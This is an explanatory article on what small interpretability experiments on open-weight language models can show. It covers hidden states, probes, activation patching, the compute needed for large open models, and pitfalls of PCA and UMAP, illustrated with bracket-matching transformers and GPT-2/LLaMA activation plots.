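# What small interpretability experiments on open-weight models can show

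## What a small interpretability experiment measures

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks, rather than their outputs. Researchers today usually apply it to large language models, which take in text and give a probability for every possible next piece of text. Training, not an engineer, sets the millions or billions of numbers (parameters) inside such a model, so the people who build it mostly cannot say how it arrives at an answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for understanding a network, which is to know enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as more precise control.

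Much of the evidence comes from small experiments in which one person or a few people download a public model, run text through it on one or a few graphics cards (the processors that do the model's arithmetic), and record or change the numbers computed inside it. What such an experiment can show depends on what those numbers are.

### From a sentence to a matrix

GPT-2 small, a model with about 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list of 50,257. A program called a tokeniser splits the sentence "The film was great." into five tokens: four words and the full stop. For each token, the model has a stored list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, to which it adds another list that encodes the token's position. The five resulting lists of numbers, or vectors, then pass through 12 layers.

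Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small, which move information between tokens. A head computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query with the keys of that token and every earlier one, then turns the results into weights that sum to one. These weights set how much of each token's value the head adds to the current token's vector. At the full stop, a head might put most of its weight on "great" and so add information about that word to the full stop's vector. The second part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 768 numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), divides the work roughly this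 way, with attention routing and combining information across positions, and MLPs transforming it and often retrieving facts.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

so that $h_\ell$ is the embedding plus the output of every attention head and MLP up to that point. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state. After the last layer the model converts each token's final hidden state into one score per entry in the token list, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. The additive form is a large part of why transformers (the architecture that nearly all language models share) suit this kind of study: a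 researcher can isolate what one head contributed, then take it out or swap it for something else.

The five tokens have produced 65 hidden states, counting the embeddings, or about 50,000 numbers. Hardly any experiment uses all of them. The experimenter picks a layer and a token position. In GPT-2, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's hidden state can carry information about the whole sentence. Many experiments use that one, while others average over all the tokens. Each sentence gives one row of 768 numbers, so a thousand sentences give a matrix with n = 1,000 rows and d = 768 columns. That matrix is the raw measurement. A different layer or position would give a different matrix, and a finding from one may not hold for another.

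A single column rarely corresponds to a concept such as "praise". Barez and colleagues explain that nothing in the residual stream singles out its individual axes, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the neighbouring parameters to match, and have the same model. The axes do matter inside an MLP, but single neurons there often respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with single attention heads. Most analyses therefore look for directions. A direction is a vector $w$ of $d$ numbers, and the product $w \cdot h$ gives the position of hidden state $h$ along it. The idea that concepts generally correspond to directions is a hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues treat as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

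### Four ways to be small

"Small" can refer to the number of parameters, prompts, or models, or to the amount of compute, and an experiment may be small in one respect and large in another.

Barez and colleagues class models with fewer than 1 billion parameters as small, those with 1 to 10 billion as medium, and those with more as large. An experimenter with one graphics card mostly works with small and medium models.

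Small experiments commonly use a few hundred or a few thousand sentences as prompts. With 200 sentences and 768 activation values for each sentence, some direction nearly always separates any two groups perfectly, even groups assigned by coin toss. The experimenter can only tell whether the direction means anything by testing it on sentences that weren't used to find it.

Training starts from random parameters, which are set by a random generator's starting number, called the seed. Two models that differ only in their seed end up with different parameters. An experiment on one trained model therefore has a sample of one for any claim about models in general, however many prompts it uses.

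Computing is the easiest of the four to quantify. A parameter stored at 16 bits takes 2 bytes, so a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 GB and fits on a good consumer graphics card. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and takes about 810 GB at 16 bits, or 405 GB with less precise 8-bit storage. A common data-centre card holds 80 GB, so the parameters alone need eleven cards at 16 bits or six at 8 bits, and processing text requires additional memory.

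The recorded hidden states also need storage. At 4,096 numbers per token and 16 bits per number, one million tokens take about 8 GB per layer, and a model of that width typically has around 32 layers. But the last-token states of a thousand sentences take only about 8 MB per layer, so a plot or a simple classifier needs very little computing once the model runs. Some other methods are out of reach for an individual even on a mid-sized model. Barez and colleagues cite thousands of GPU-hours for training cross-layer transcoders, networks that re-express a model's computation as a sparse set of units across all its layers, on a model of 9 billion parameters.

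### Access and compute

Outside researchers face two separate obstacles to studying the best models. They may not have access to the hidden states, and they may lack the compute to run the model and store the results.

Access is generally the obstacle to experiments on frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. Their developers sell access through an interface that returns text, and Barez and colleagues note that such deployments often rule out both recording the internal activity and intervening on it. The developers themselves can do both. In 2024, according to the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Anthropic extracted millions of interpretable features from its Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI broke GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million patterns. Outsiders could browse 65,536 of the GPT-4 patterns on a web page, but they could not run GPT-4 and examine its internal activity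 themselves.

Open-weight models remove the access problem because their developers publish the parameters for anyone to download and run, as ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026) explains in covering Amazon's first such release. The licence may still carry conditions, such as Ergo's limit on resale by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue, but these seldom affect someone who wants to record hidden states.

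Open-weight models have also become very large. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and called it the first open model of that size. The weights were out by 28 July, according to 36氪's Chinese news report *Kimi K3正式开源，3万亿模型权重全球开放* (2026). The leading Chinese models before it, Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, had 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. Two later Western releases are smaller. Mistral Large 4 has about 1 trillion parameters, according to Stanciuc's October report, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026), and Ergo followed in December with 1.1 trillion. Kimi K3 therefore still appears to be the largest open-weight model.

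These models are not far behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly.

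So a researcher can have full access to a model a few months behind the frontier. Running it is another matter:

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 8 bits | 80 GB cards needed at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 0.25 GB | 0.12 GB | 1 |
| A 7-billion model | 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB | 11 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2,200 GB | 1,100 GB | 28 |
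| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 70 |

The card counts cover only the parameters. Ergo and Kimi K3 are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a small part of the network. Ergo uses 55 billion of its parameters per token, and Kimi K3 activates 16 of its 896 expert blocks. This saves arithmetic but not much memory, because the next token may need different experts. Barez and colleagues point out that changing a hidden state at one layer can change which experts later layers select, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the change itself from the effect of the rerouting.

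A researcher can rent GPUs and load the weights onto them. Paying to use a copy that someone else hosts is cheaper, but a hosting service normally returns only text, so the researcher can't see the hidden states even though the model is open.

The four-month lag applies to models whose internals few individuals can examine. Small experiments typically use much older or much weaker models, such as GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Compute limits most of this work more than the lag does.

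### Why people use small open models anyway

Researchers keep experiments small partly so they can repeat them. They can run a one-minute experiment a hundred times with different prompts, layers and random controls, but a researcher who has time for only one run will skip the controls.

Researchers can also read and overwrite any value at any layer of a downloaded model, which no commercial interface for a frontier model allows.

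Outsiders can repeat an experiment on an open-weight model. Anyone who runs the same text through the GPT-2 file from 2019 still gets the same hidden states, apart from rounding. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on the model behind Golden Gate Claude, a public demonstration in May 2024 for which Anthropic turned up a single internal feature of Claude 3 Sonnet until the model steered nearly every conversation to the Golden Gate Bridge. Willison noted that the demonstration seemed to have gone about 24 hours after its release.

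Some developers publish more than the finished parameters. Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, comes with 154 checkpoints (copies saved during training) per model, so a researcher can see when an internal structure first appears. Models of every size were trained on the data in the same order. The Olmo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, come with their full training data, training process and checkpoints, which Willison notes is unusual among open-weight models. With access to the training data, a researcher can check whether a model was trained on a particular test sentence.

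Interpretability papers often study models from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. Researchers choose these partly out of habit and partly because shared tools exist for them. One such tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a model's hidden states from a few active units out of a large set. Researchers have published sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so people who can't afford to train their own can download them.

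### Five levels of claim

Suppose an experimenter wants to know what GPT-2 small does with sentiment, meaning whether a text is favourable or unfavourable to its subject. They collect 1,000 film reviews, half of them favourable, and record the last-token hidden state of each at a middle layer. They might then make five claims: that structure related to sentiment is visible in the hidden states, that sentiment can be decoded from them, that the model uses this information, that other models do the same, and that the finding holds for a closed frontier model. Each claim needs evidence beyond what the previous one requires.

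To look for visible structure, the experimenter reduces the 768 columns to two, plots each review as a dot and colours the dots by sentiment. If the two colours form separate clusters, the hidden states differ between the groups, but sentiment may not be the cause. If the favourable reviews came from one website and the hostile ones from another, for example, the clusters may reflect length or punctuation. A plot without clusters is also inconclusive, since sentiment may lie along a direction lost in the reduction.

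To show that sentiment is decodable, the experimenter trains a probe, a simple classifier that looks for a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ such that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for favourable reviews and negative for hostile ones. Suppose the probe is trained on 800 reviews and classifies 180 of the other 200 correctly. This result is firmer than a plot because somebody else can check the number and because the probe will detect a real but faint signal. But the sentiment was already in the input. The word "great" enters the model through the embedding table, and the probe may only be detecting that word a few layers later. Running the same probe on an untrained network of the same shape is one way to check. Even if the probe picks up something more abstract, it shows only that the information is there, not that the model uses it.

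To test whether the model uses the information, the experimenter has to change the hidden state and see how the output changes. One way is to remove the direction by scaling $w$ to length one, replacing $h$ with $h - (w \cdot h)\,w$, and running the rest of the model. Another is activation patching. The experimenter runs "The film was terrible. Overall, it was", stores a hidden state, and inserts it at the same layer and token position in a run on "The film was great. Overall, it was". The two prompts have the same number of tokens, so the positions line up. If "good" becomes less likely as the next word and "bad" more likely, something in the swapped vector affects the output.

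Patching a whole hidden state replaces everything in it, so patching alone cannot show that the probe's direction is what affects the output. Changing only that direction can show this, provided that an equally large change in a random direction does not have the same effect. The comparison is needed because a large enough change in any direction will disturb the output.

Even a clean result is narrower than it may look. For example, researchers have found a single direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues note that this does not show that the direction is the only way the model represents refusal, or that it captures the whole representation. They also consider changing a behaviour much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism behind it.

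The next claim is that other models share the finding, and testing it means repeating the work with other seeds, sizes and families. Other models can show the same pattern, for instance that one direction in the middle layers carries sentiment and that removing it changes the continuation. The direction itself cannot be transferred, because it has 768 entries in GPT-2 small and would need 4,096 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and the axes do not correspond even between two models of equal width. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which models arrive at similar algorithms, from strong universality, in which the representations themselves converge. They find decent support for the weak form. The evidence for the strong form is thinner and rests largely on similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile.

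Which result the experimenter repeats also matters. A probe that works in ten models shows that sentiment can be decoded from each of them, but not that any of them uses that information.

An outsider can run none of these tests on a closed frontier model. They can check that its answers respond to sentiment, but any competent system's answers would, and two models with identical outputs may compute them quite differently. Unless the developer opens the model or publishes its own measurements, the claim has to rest on extrapolation from open models. Extrapolating from several model families, with sizes from 1 billion to hundreds of billions of parameters, gives much stronger evidence than extrapolating from GPT-2 alone. How much stronger is disputed, as is whether safety research needs frontier models at all.

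## Principal component analysis, tested on bracket-matching transformers

The experimenter has 768 numbers for each of 1,000 film reviews, but a plot can show only two. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to reduce them, finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most, and the experimenter plots each review's position along the first two. It is easy to read too much into these plots, because random data can produce smooth and striking shapes, and the directions with the most variance need not be the ones the model relies on. A study of small transformers that match brackets tested how much of a model's behaviour remains when only the highest-variance directions are kept.

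### From a matrix to a plot

Let $X$ be the $n \times d$ matrix of hidden states. The experimenter first centres it, which means computing the average row $\mu$ and subtracting it from every row. The centred matrix $\hat X$ then gives the covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{n-1}\,\hat X^{\top}\hat X$$

The covariance matrix is a $d \times d$ table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each column, and each other entry measures how much two columns rise and fall together.

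The next step is to find the eigenvectors of $C$, which are directions $w_k$ of length one that satisfy $C w_k = \lambda_k w_k$. The number $\lambda_k$, called an eigenvalue, equals the variance of the data along $w_k$. Sorting the eigenvalues from largest to smallest puts the principal components in order. The first is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all those before it. The position of review $i$ along component $k$ is

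$$z_{ik} = w_k \cdot (h_i - \mu)$$

and the usual plot puts $z_{i1}$ on one axis and $z_{i2}$ on the other. The explained variance of component $k$ is its share of the total, $\lambda_k / \sum_j \lambda_j$.

If there were only two columns, each with variance 5, and their covariance was 4, the eigenvectors would lie along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 9 and 1. The first component would explain 90% of the variance. Keeping only that component would move every point onto one diagonal line and lose the remaining 10% of the variance.

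The University of Michigan's statistics resource SOCR derives PCA in two ways, by maximising the variance kept and by minimising the squared reconstruction error, and proves that they are equivalent. So if two components explain 30% of the variance, a plot of them leaves out 70% of the squared distance from the mean. Many programs skip the covariance matrix and find the same directions by applying singular value decomposition (SVD) to $\hat X$.

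PCA has other advantages over the nonlinear methods t-SNE and UMAP. The same matrix always gives the same components, apart from their signs and any ties between eigenvalues. PCA is also linear, so each component is a direction in the original space that the experimenter can remove from a hidden state or patch. The experimenter can also fit PCA on one set of hidden states and project another set onto the same axes to make the two plots comparable, as Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) do in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*.

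Principal components depend only on the covariance matrix, and very different data can share one. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) illustrates this with three sets of points that have identical principal components: a single oval cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur. PCA describes the oval cloud fully, but for the dinosaur it gives two perpendicular axes that don't show that the points lie along one continuous line.

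### What pure noise looks like

An explained variance of 5% or 60% means little without a baseline. Suppose an experimenter has 200 prompts and a model with 2,048 numbers per hidden state, and every number is independent random noise with the same variance. No direction is special, so each of the 2,048 directions truly holds 0.05% of the variance. But 200 centred rows can vary along at most 199 directions, which raises the average share to 0.5%, and PCA puts the directions that came out largest by chance at the front. A result from random matrix theory, the Marchenko-Pastur law, gives the approximate size of the first component:

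$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_j \lambda_j} \approx \frac{\left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2}{d} = \frac{(1+3.2)^2}{2048} \approx 0.9\%$$

For the film reviews, with 1,000 rows and 768 columns, the same formula gives about 0.5%.

Real hidden states easily exceed this baseline because their columns differ in variance and are correlated for many reasons. A first component that explains 10% of the variance therefore rules out pure noise but little else. Parallel analysis, which SOCR lists among the ways to choose how many components to keep, is a stricter test. It runs PCA on random data of the same size and keeps only the components that explain more variance than their random counterparts. One version shuffles each column separately, which preserves each column's variance but breaks the correlations between columns. If the first component is just as large after shuffling, a single high-variance column probably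 accounts for it.

### Random walks make smooth curves

Noise is the wrong baseline when the rows come in an order and each one builds on the last. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA gives for a random walk, a path in which every point is the previous point plus a random step:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

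They wanted to understand plots of a network's parameters over the course of training, but the mathematics applies to any running sum.

In a space with many more dimensions than there are steps, independent random steps are almost exactly at right angles to one another. The distance between two points on the path then depends almost entirely on how many steps separate them, and hardly at all on which steps the walk happened to take. Since the shape of a PCA plot depends only on the distances between points, nearly every such walk produces the same plot. For a long walk of $n$ steps, the eigenvalues are proportional to $n^2/(\pi^2 k^2)$. The sum $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots$ equals $\pi^2/6$, so component $k$ explains a share of

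$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The first component explains 61% of the variance and the second explains 15%. The first 12 together explain about 95%. A two-dimensional plot would therefore capture about three quarters of the variance, even though the process has no preferred direction.

The plot also looks orderly, because the position of point $t$ along component $k$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t/n)$. The first component traces half a cosine wave and the second traces a whole one. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting one against the other gives a parabola. Other pairs give loops and figures of eight, known as Lissajous curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the curves matched the formula closely. The steps can follow any distribution, provided that they average zero and spread over many more directions than there are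 steps.

If the steps of the random walk share a constant drift, the first component captures the drift and the others behave as before. If something pulls the walk back towards a centre, the curves break down once the walk is long enough for the pull to matter, and with a very strong pull the points become independent noise. The about 25 million parameters of ResNet-50, an image classifier, moved during training much like a random walk with a large drift.

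In neuroscience, M. Shinn's 2023 paper on "phantom oscillations" gave a broader version of the same warning. Dyer and Kording explain that PCA yields wave-like components whenever signals are smooth in time or space, or are shifted copies of one another, even if the data contain no oscillation.

### Paths through the layers

This baseline matters for language models because the residual stream is a running sum. GPT-2 small has 13 hidden states per token, counting the embedding. If every layer added a random vector of the same length, the first component of those 13 points would still explain about 61% of the variance, and a plot of the first two components would be a parabola with its bend at layer 6. A reader could easily mistake that bend for the point where the model switches from reading the input to preparing an answer.

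A trained model's layers add vectors that are not random and that differ in length. The experimenter can control for the differences in length by keeping the length of each layer's update, randomizing its direction, and running PCA on the resulting path. Only the differences between the real path and this control need explaining. The experimenter can also run PCA on the updates themselves, $h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$, because independent updates of equal length would give roughly equal components and no curve.

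*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) shows why the choice of control matters. It follows single coordinates of the residual stream through the layers, plots each one's value against its rate of change, and counts the path's rotations. The mean was 10.74, against roughly zero in shuffled controls. But if the shuffling scrambled the order of the layers, it also destroyed the running sum of layer outputs, so a random walk with realistic step sizes would have been a harder test. Dyer and Kording cite a similar problem in neuroscience, where jPCA, a relative of PCA designed to find rotations, has found them in data that had none. The study's other experiment is less open to this objection. It moved hidden states to different points in the plane of the principal components and followed them through the next 12 sublayers. The paper describes the resulting motion as self-correcting.

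Paths across tokens need similar care, although the model doesn't sum over tokens in the same way. Neighbouring tokens share most of their preceding text. In GPT-2 they also receive position vectors that change gradually with position, and Ning and colleagues found that these vectors form a helix in many dimensions. PCA tends to turn any smooth sequence into waves, so a helical plot alone doesn't show that the model uses a helix.

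A curve in a PCA plot can still be meaningful. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applies PCA to the outputs of transformers saved at successive points in training, and the resulting paths have the same kind of turning points that random walks produce. The paper treats the trend as meaningful only because the models' loss on unfamiliar kinds of input, which is measured without PCA, shows the same trend.

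The pattern of components can also help distinguish phantom oscillations from real structure. According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), phantom oscillations typically appear at several frequencies, one per component, with the lower frequencies explaining more variance. In the paper's model, which was trained on nuclear physics, the first two components of the proton-number embeddings instead separated even numbers from odd ones. Smoothness could not easily have produced that split, because neighbouring numbers ended up far apart.

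### When a few numbers take over

Some coordinates of a hidden state can be far larger than the rest, and researchers call the extreme cases massive activations. Suppose 767 coordinates each have a variance of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 50, so a variance of 2,500. The first principal component will explain about 77% of the variance and will be almost identical to that one coordinate. Any difference between favourable and hostile reviews in the other 767 coordinates will appear in the later components.

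Certain tokens can have the same effect. Ning and colleagues measured the length of the hidden-state vector at every position in passages from old books and found a large spike at the first token in both GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B. The spike was not limited to the special marker that normally begins LLaMA's inputs. If the first token's vector in a 1,024-token passage is 30 times as long as each of the others, its squared length is 900 times that of each other vector. That token would then make up nearly half of the total squared length that uncentred PCA divides among its components.

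The film-review experimenter avoids this by recording only the last token. But the last token's position depends on the length of the review, so if the favourable reviews tend to be longer, the first component may separate the two groups by length. Colouring the same plot by length would show whether this is happening, and cutting all the reviews to the same number of tokens would mostly prevent it.

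The experimenter can also process the matrix before running PCA, but each option has a cost:

| Step | What it removes | What it leaves or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Centre each column | Values that are large but the same in every row | Large values that vary between rows |
| Divide each column by its standard deviation | Differences in scale between columns | Gives nearly constant columns as much weight as the others |
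| Scale each hidden state to length one | Differences in length between tokens | A coordinate that dominates every row still does |
| Drop the first token or the largest coordinates | The outliers themselves | Whatever the model does with them |

Papers differ in which of these steps they take. Ning and colleagues leave out centring to keep the origin in its place in the plot. Without centring, the calculation effectively uses $C + \mu\mu^{\top}$ (apart from a small factor), so when the mean $\mu$ is large, the first component mostly points towards it. The reported share of variance then also reflects how far the whole cloud is from the origin. Two papers may therefore report very different explained variance for the same model only because one centred the data and the other did not.

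Dropping the outliers makes the plot clearer, but they may have a function. Ning and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues that found they have uses inside the model, including acting as a bias term, a roughly constant quantity that the model adds to its calculations.

### Variance is not use

PCA takes no account of what the model does next. Suppose some later part of the model reads a single number from the hidden state, $y = v \cdot h$, where $v$ is a fixed list of weights. The variance of that number is

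$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(v \cdot w_k)^2$$

Each component contributes its variance times its squared weight in the model to the variance in $y$. A component with variance 100 and weight zero contributes nothing, while one with variance 0.01 and weight 30 contributes 9. If these were the only two components, the second would explain 0.01% of the variance in the hidden states but all of the variance in $y$.

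A model may never use a high-variance component, and its answer may depend on one with too little variance to plot. Researchers can test how often this happens in trained models by discarding the low-variance directions, running the rest of the model on what remains and checking whether its behavior changes.

### The bracket experiment

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, ran this test on transformers they had trained themselves. They chose a task with a known solution. In a Dyck language, every sentence is a string of brackets in which each opening bracket has a matching closing one, as in "([])[]". The main experiments used 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. To predict the type of a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. The researchers scored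 only the harder cases, in which the matching brackets were at least ten positions apart.

The model had two layers with one attention head each, and its hidden states had 32 numbers. Friedman and colleagues trained it on 200,000 sentences, repeated the training with three seeds, and tested on sets of 20,000 sentences that differed from the training data in specific ways:

- Seen structures had the same arrangement of opening and closing brackets as some training sentence, but with different bracket types.
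- Unseen structures had an arrangement that never occurred in training.
- Unseen depths came from a language that allowed nesting up to 20 deep.

The full model was perfect on familiar structures, nearly perfect on new ones and about 75% accurate on the deeper sentences.

The researchers then plotted the second layer's keys and queries, the vectors that determine where attention goes, as an interpretability study normally would. The direction of a vector in the first two components reflected how deeply the bracket was nested, and its length reflected the position in the sentence. The third component separated odd depths from even ones. This fits an algorithm that other researchers had written by hand for the task, in which the first layer works out the depth at each position and the second looks for the latest opening bracket at the matching depth.

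To find out whether these few components were enough, Friedman and colleagues collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sentences, applied SVD to them together, and kept only the first $r$ directions. The attention score, which is normally a sum over all 32 directions, became

$$q \cdot k \approx \sum_{i=1}^{r} (q \cdot w_i)(k \cdot w_i)$$

The rest of the model stayed the same. The researchers also tried k-means clustering, which sorts vectors into a chosen number of groups, and replaced every key and query with the centre of its nearest group. For each version, they measured how often it made the same prediction as the full model and how much its attention pattern differed from the original.

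On bracket structures seen in training, a simplified model that kept only four of 32 directions agreed with the full model nearly 100% of the time. On unseen structures, the full model still got almost everything right, but the simplified model disagreed with it much more often. Testing only on seen structures would therefore have wrongly suggested that the four directions captured the mechanism. Simplifying by clustering produced the same kind of gap. With eight directions, the simplified model also failed on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the full model handled correctly.

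The failure on deeper nesting is not very surprising. No bracket in the training sentences was nested more than ten deep, so SVD could not find directions that matter only beyond that depth. The failure on unseen structures is harder to dismiss, because they used the same bracket types and stayed within the same maximum depth as the training sentences.

On short sentences with unseen structures, the simplified model tended to attend to a bracket that was too early in the sentence and an even number of positions from the correct one. These mistakes suggest that the simplification preserved the difference between odd and even depths but lost finer distinctions, such as between depths 4 and 6. Odd versus even depth is a high-variance feature of the keys and queries, while the finer distinctions had less variance and the model needed them more on unfamiliar sentences.

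In another simplified version, Friedman and colleagues left the keys and queries unchanged but forced the head to put all its attention on the highest-scoring token. This version matched the full model except on deep nesting, where it did slightly better. It was a poor guide to the original there because it overestimated how well the model would generalise.

### From brackets to computer code

A two-layer model of bracket strings is very different from a language model, so the researchers repeated the test on code. They trained transformers with four layers and four heads per layer to predict the next character in about 200,000 Java functions, with brackets nested at most three deep. They tested the models on new Java functions, on Java with deeper nesting, and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one head at a time and counted agreement with the full model only where the full model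 had been right.

The simplified models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on the other languages, and the difference was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.005) at every number of directions tested. There was no visible gap for deeply nested Java. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in human-written code, other clues in the context also indicate which bracket comes next.

The gap also depended on what the model was predicting. It was small for spaces and Java keywords, and larger for closing brackets and words that had appeared earlier in the function. In the most extreme case, keeping only 16 of one head's 64 directions cut agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in an unfamiliar language. That head appeared to be part of an induction mechanism, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Precise copying seems to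 need many directions, including ones with little variance.

These results are a good reason to distrust a low-dimensional account checked only on familiar inputs, but they don't show that PCA always misses something important. On SCAN, a synthetic task of turning instructions into commands, the researchers found no gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations and only a small one for longer sequences. The researchers note that fitting the components on a wider range of inputs might narrow the gaps, though weakly represented features could still drop out.

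Friedman and colleagues presented the study in July 2024 and left large language models to future work. Their concern about weak directions has a parallel in *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025), which studied a model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. *Embryology* analyzed susceptibilities rather than hidden states. Susceptibilities measure how changes to each head's parameters relate to the model's error on a particular token. The first component explained 98.8% of the variance early in training and 95.2% at the end, and it mostly tracked the average across all the heads. But the growth of the model's induction circuit showed up along the second component, even though all the components after the first together explained less than 5% of the variance.

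*Representations in Motion* (2026) uses PCA to plot the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at all 32 layers while the model performs tasks such as lying and spatial reasoning. The plots are only illustrations. The paper computes all its similarities and rotations from the full hidden states, so they don't depend on which two components come first.

### A circle of weekdays

PCA can also lead researchers to structure that interventions then confirm. In work from 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues gave open models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. When they applied PCA to the hidden states, the seven days lay in order around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Ning and colleagues cite this work as a limit on the idea that every concept is a single line, because some features need more than one direction.

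A circle suits the task because adding days corresponds to rotating around it. But the plot alone is weak evidence, for much the same reason that a parabola is weak evidence in a random walk. If the model merely represents neighbouring days as more alike than distant ones, evenly around the week, the leading components will usually be one sine wave and one cosine wave, which together draw a circle. The similarity between neighbouring days could come simply from which days people tend to mention together.

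Engels and colleagues therefore changed the hidden states, replacing one day's position on the circle with another's. When they ran the rest of the model, its answers shifted towards those the new day would give. If the model had not used the circle, its answers would have stayed the same.

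## Cluster plots of GPT-2 and LLaMA hidden states

Experimenters looking for groups rather than directions often use t-SNE or UMAP instead of PCA. Both methods are designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours, and their plots tend to show separate clusters with empty space between them. In November 2025, Ning and colleagues plotted activations from GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B with both PCA and UMAP, and found that attention outputs and MLP outputs occupy different regions. That separation is probably real, but gaps in t-SNE and UMAP plots are generally weak evidence, because strongly and very weakly clustered data can produce exactly the same t-SNE plot.

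### Attention and MLP outputs

Ning and colleagues used passages from books published before 1919, with 128 passages of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 64 passages of 2,048 tokens for LLaMA. At every layer they recorded the separate outputs of attention and the MLP before the model added them to the residual stream. Strictly speaking, these vectors are updates to the hidden state rather than hidden states. The paper identifies its GPT-2 model as GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, but numbers the layers from 0 to 11. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers and GPT-2 Small has 12, so anyone repeating the work should probably start with GPT-2 Small.

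The plots cover only the middle layers (2 to 8 in GPT-2 and 6 to 27 in LLaMA), a choice the researchers call somewhat arbitrary. They left out the first token because its vector is extremely long, and used PCA to reduce LLaMA's vectors from 4,096 dimensions to 512.

The PCA components were fitted to all the vectors, but the plots show averages over the passages, which makes gaps look wider. Suppose attention and MLP outputs each have a standard deviation of 1 along some axis, and their means are 1 apart. Individual outputs overlap heavily. Averages over 64 independent passages have a standard deviation of only 1/8, so the two groups of averages are eight standard deviations apart. The UMAP plots avoid this problem because they show individual vectors. UMAP was fitted to 100,000 randomly chosen vectors and then used to place 500,000 others.

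UMAP involves random steps, and a peer reviewer asked how stable the plots were. Ning and colleagues repeated the plots and found the separation every time in both models. The GPT-2 plots hardly changed. In three of the six runs they show, the LLaMA plot had a few stray points so far out that everything else shrank into a small area.

They looked for the strays in 15 of the 64 passages and found some in two. One passage had a single stray among 90,068 vectors. It was the MLP output in layer 20 for the full stop after the recipe heading "Russian Pancakes". The other passage had 137, all from attention in layer 19 and nearly all for the vertical-bar character. The full stop's vector and one of the vertical-bar vectors were almost at right angles (cosine similarity about 0.08), but UMAP drew them almost on top of each other. A full day of adjusting the settings did not remove the strays.

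So the separation is not an accident of one UMAP run, and since it also appears under PCA, which is linear, it probably exists in the original vectors. It is less clear that training produced it, because attention and the MLP write to the residual stream through different matrices. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) describes each attention head's contribution as low-rank and the MLP's as full-rank. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024) also notes that head outputs have fairly few dimensions before a linear map takes them into the residual stream. A head in GPT-2 small can write along only 64 of the 768 directions, although all 12 heads together could cover the whole space.

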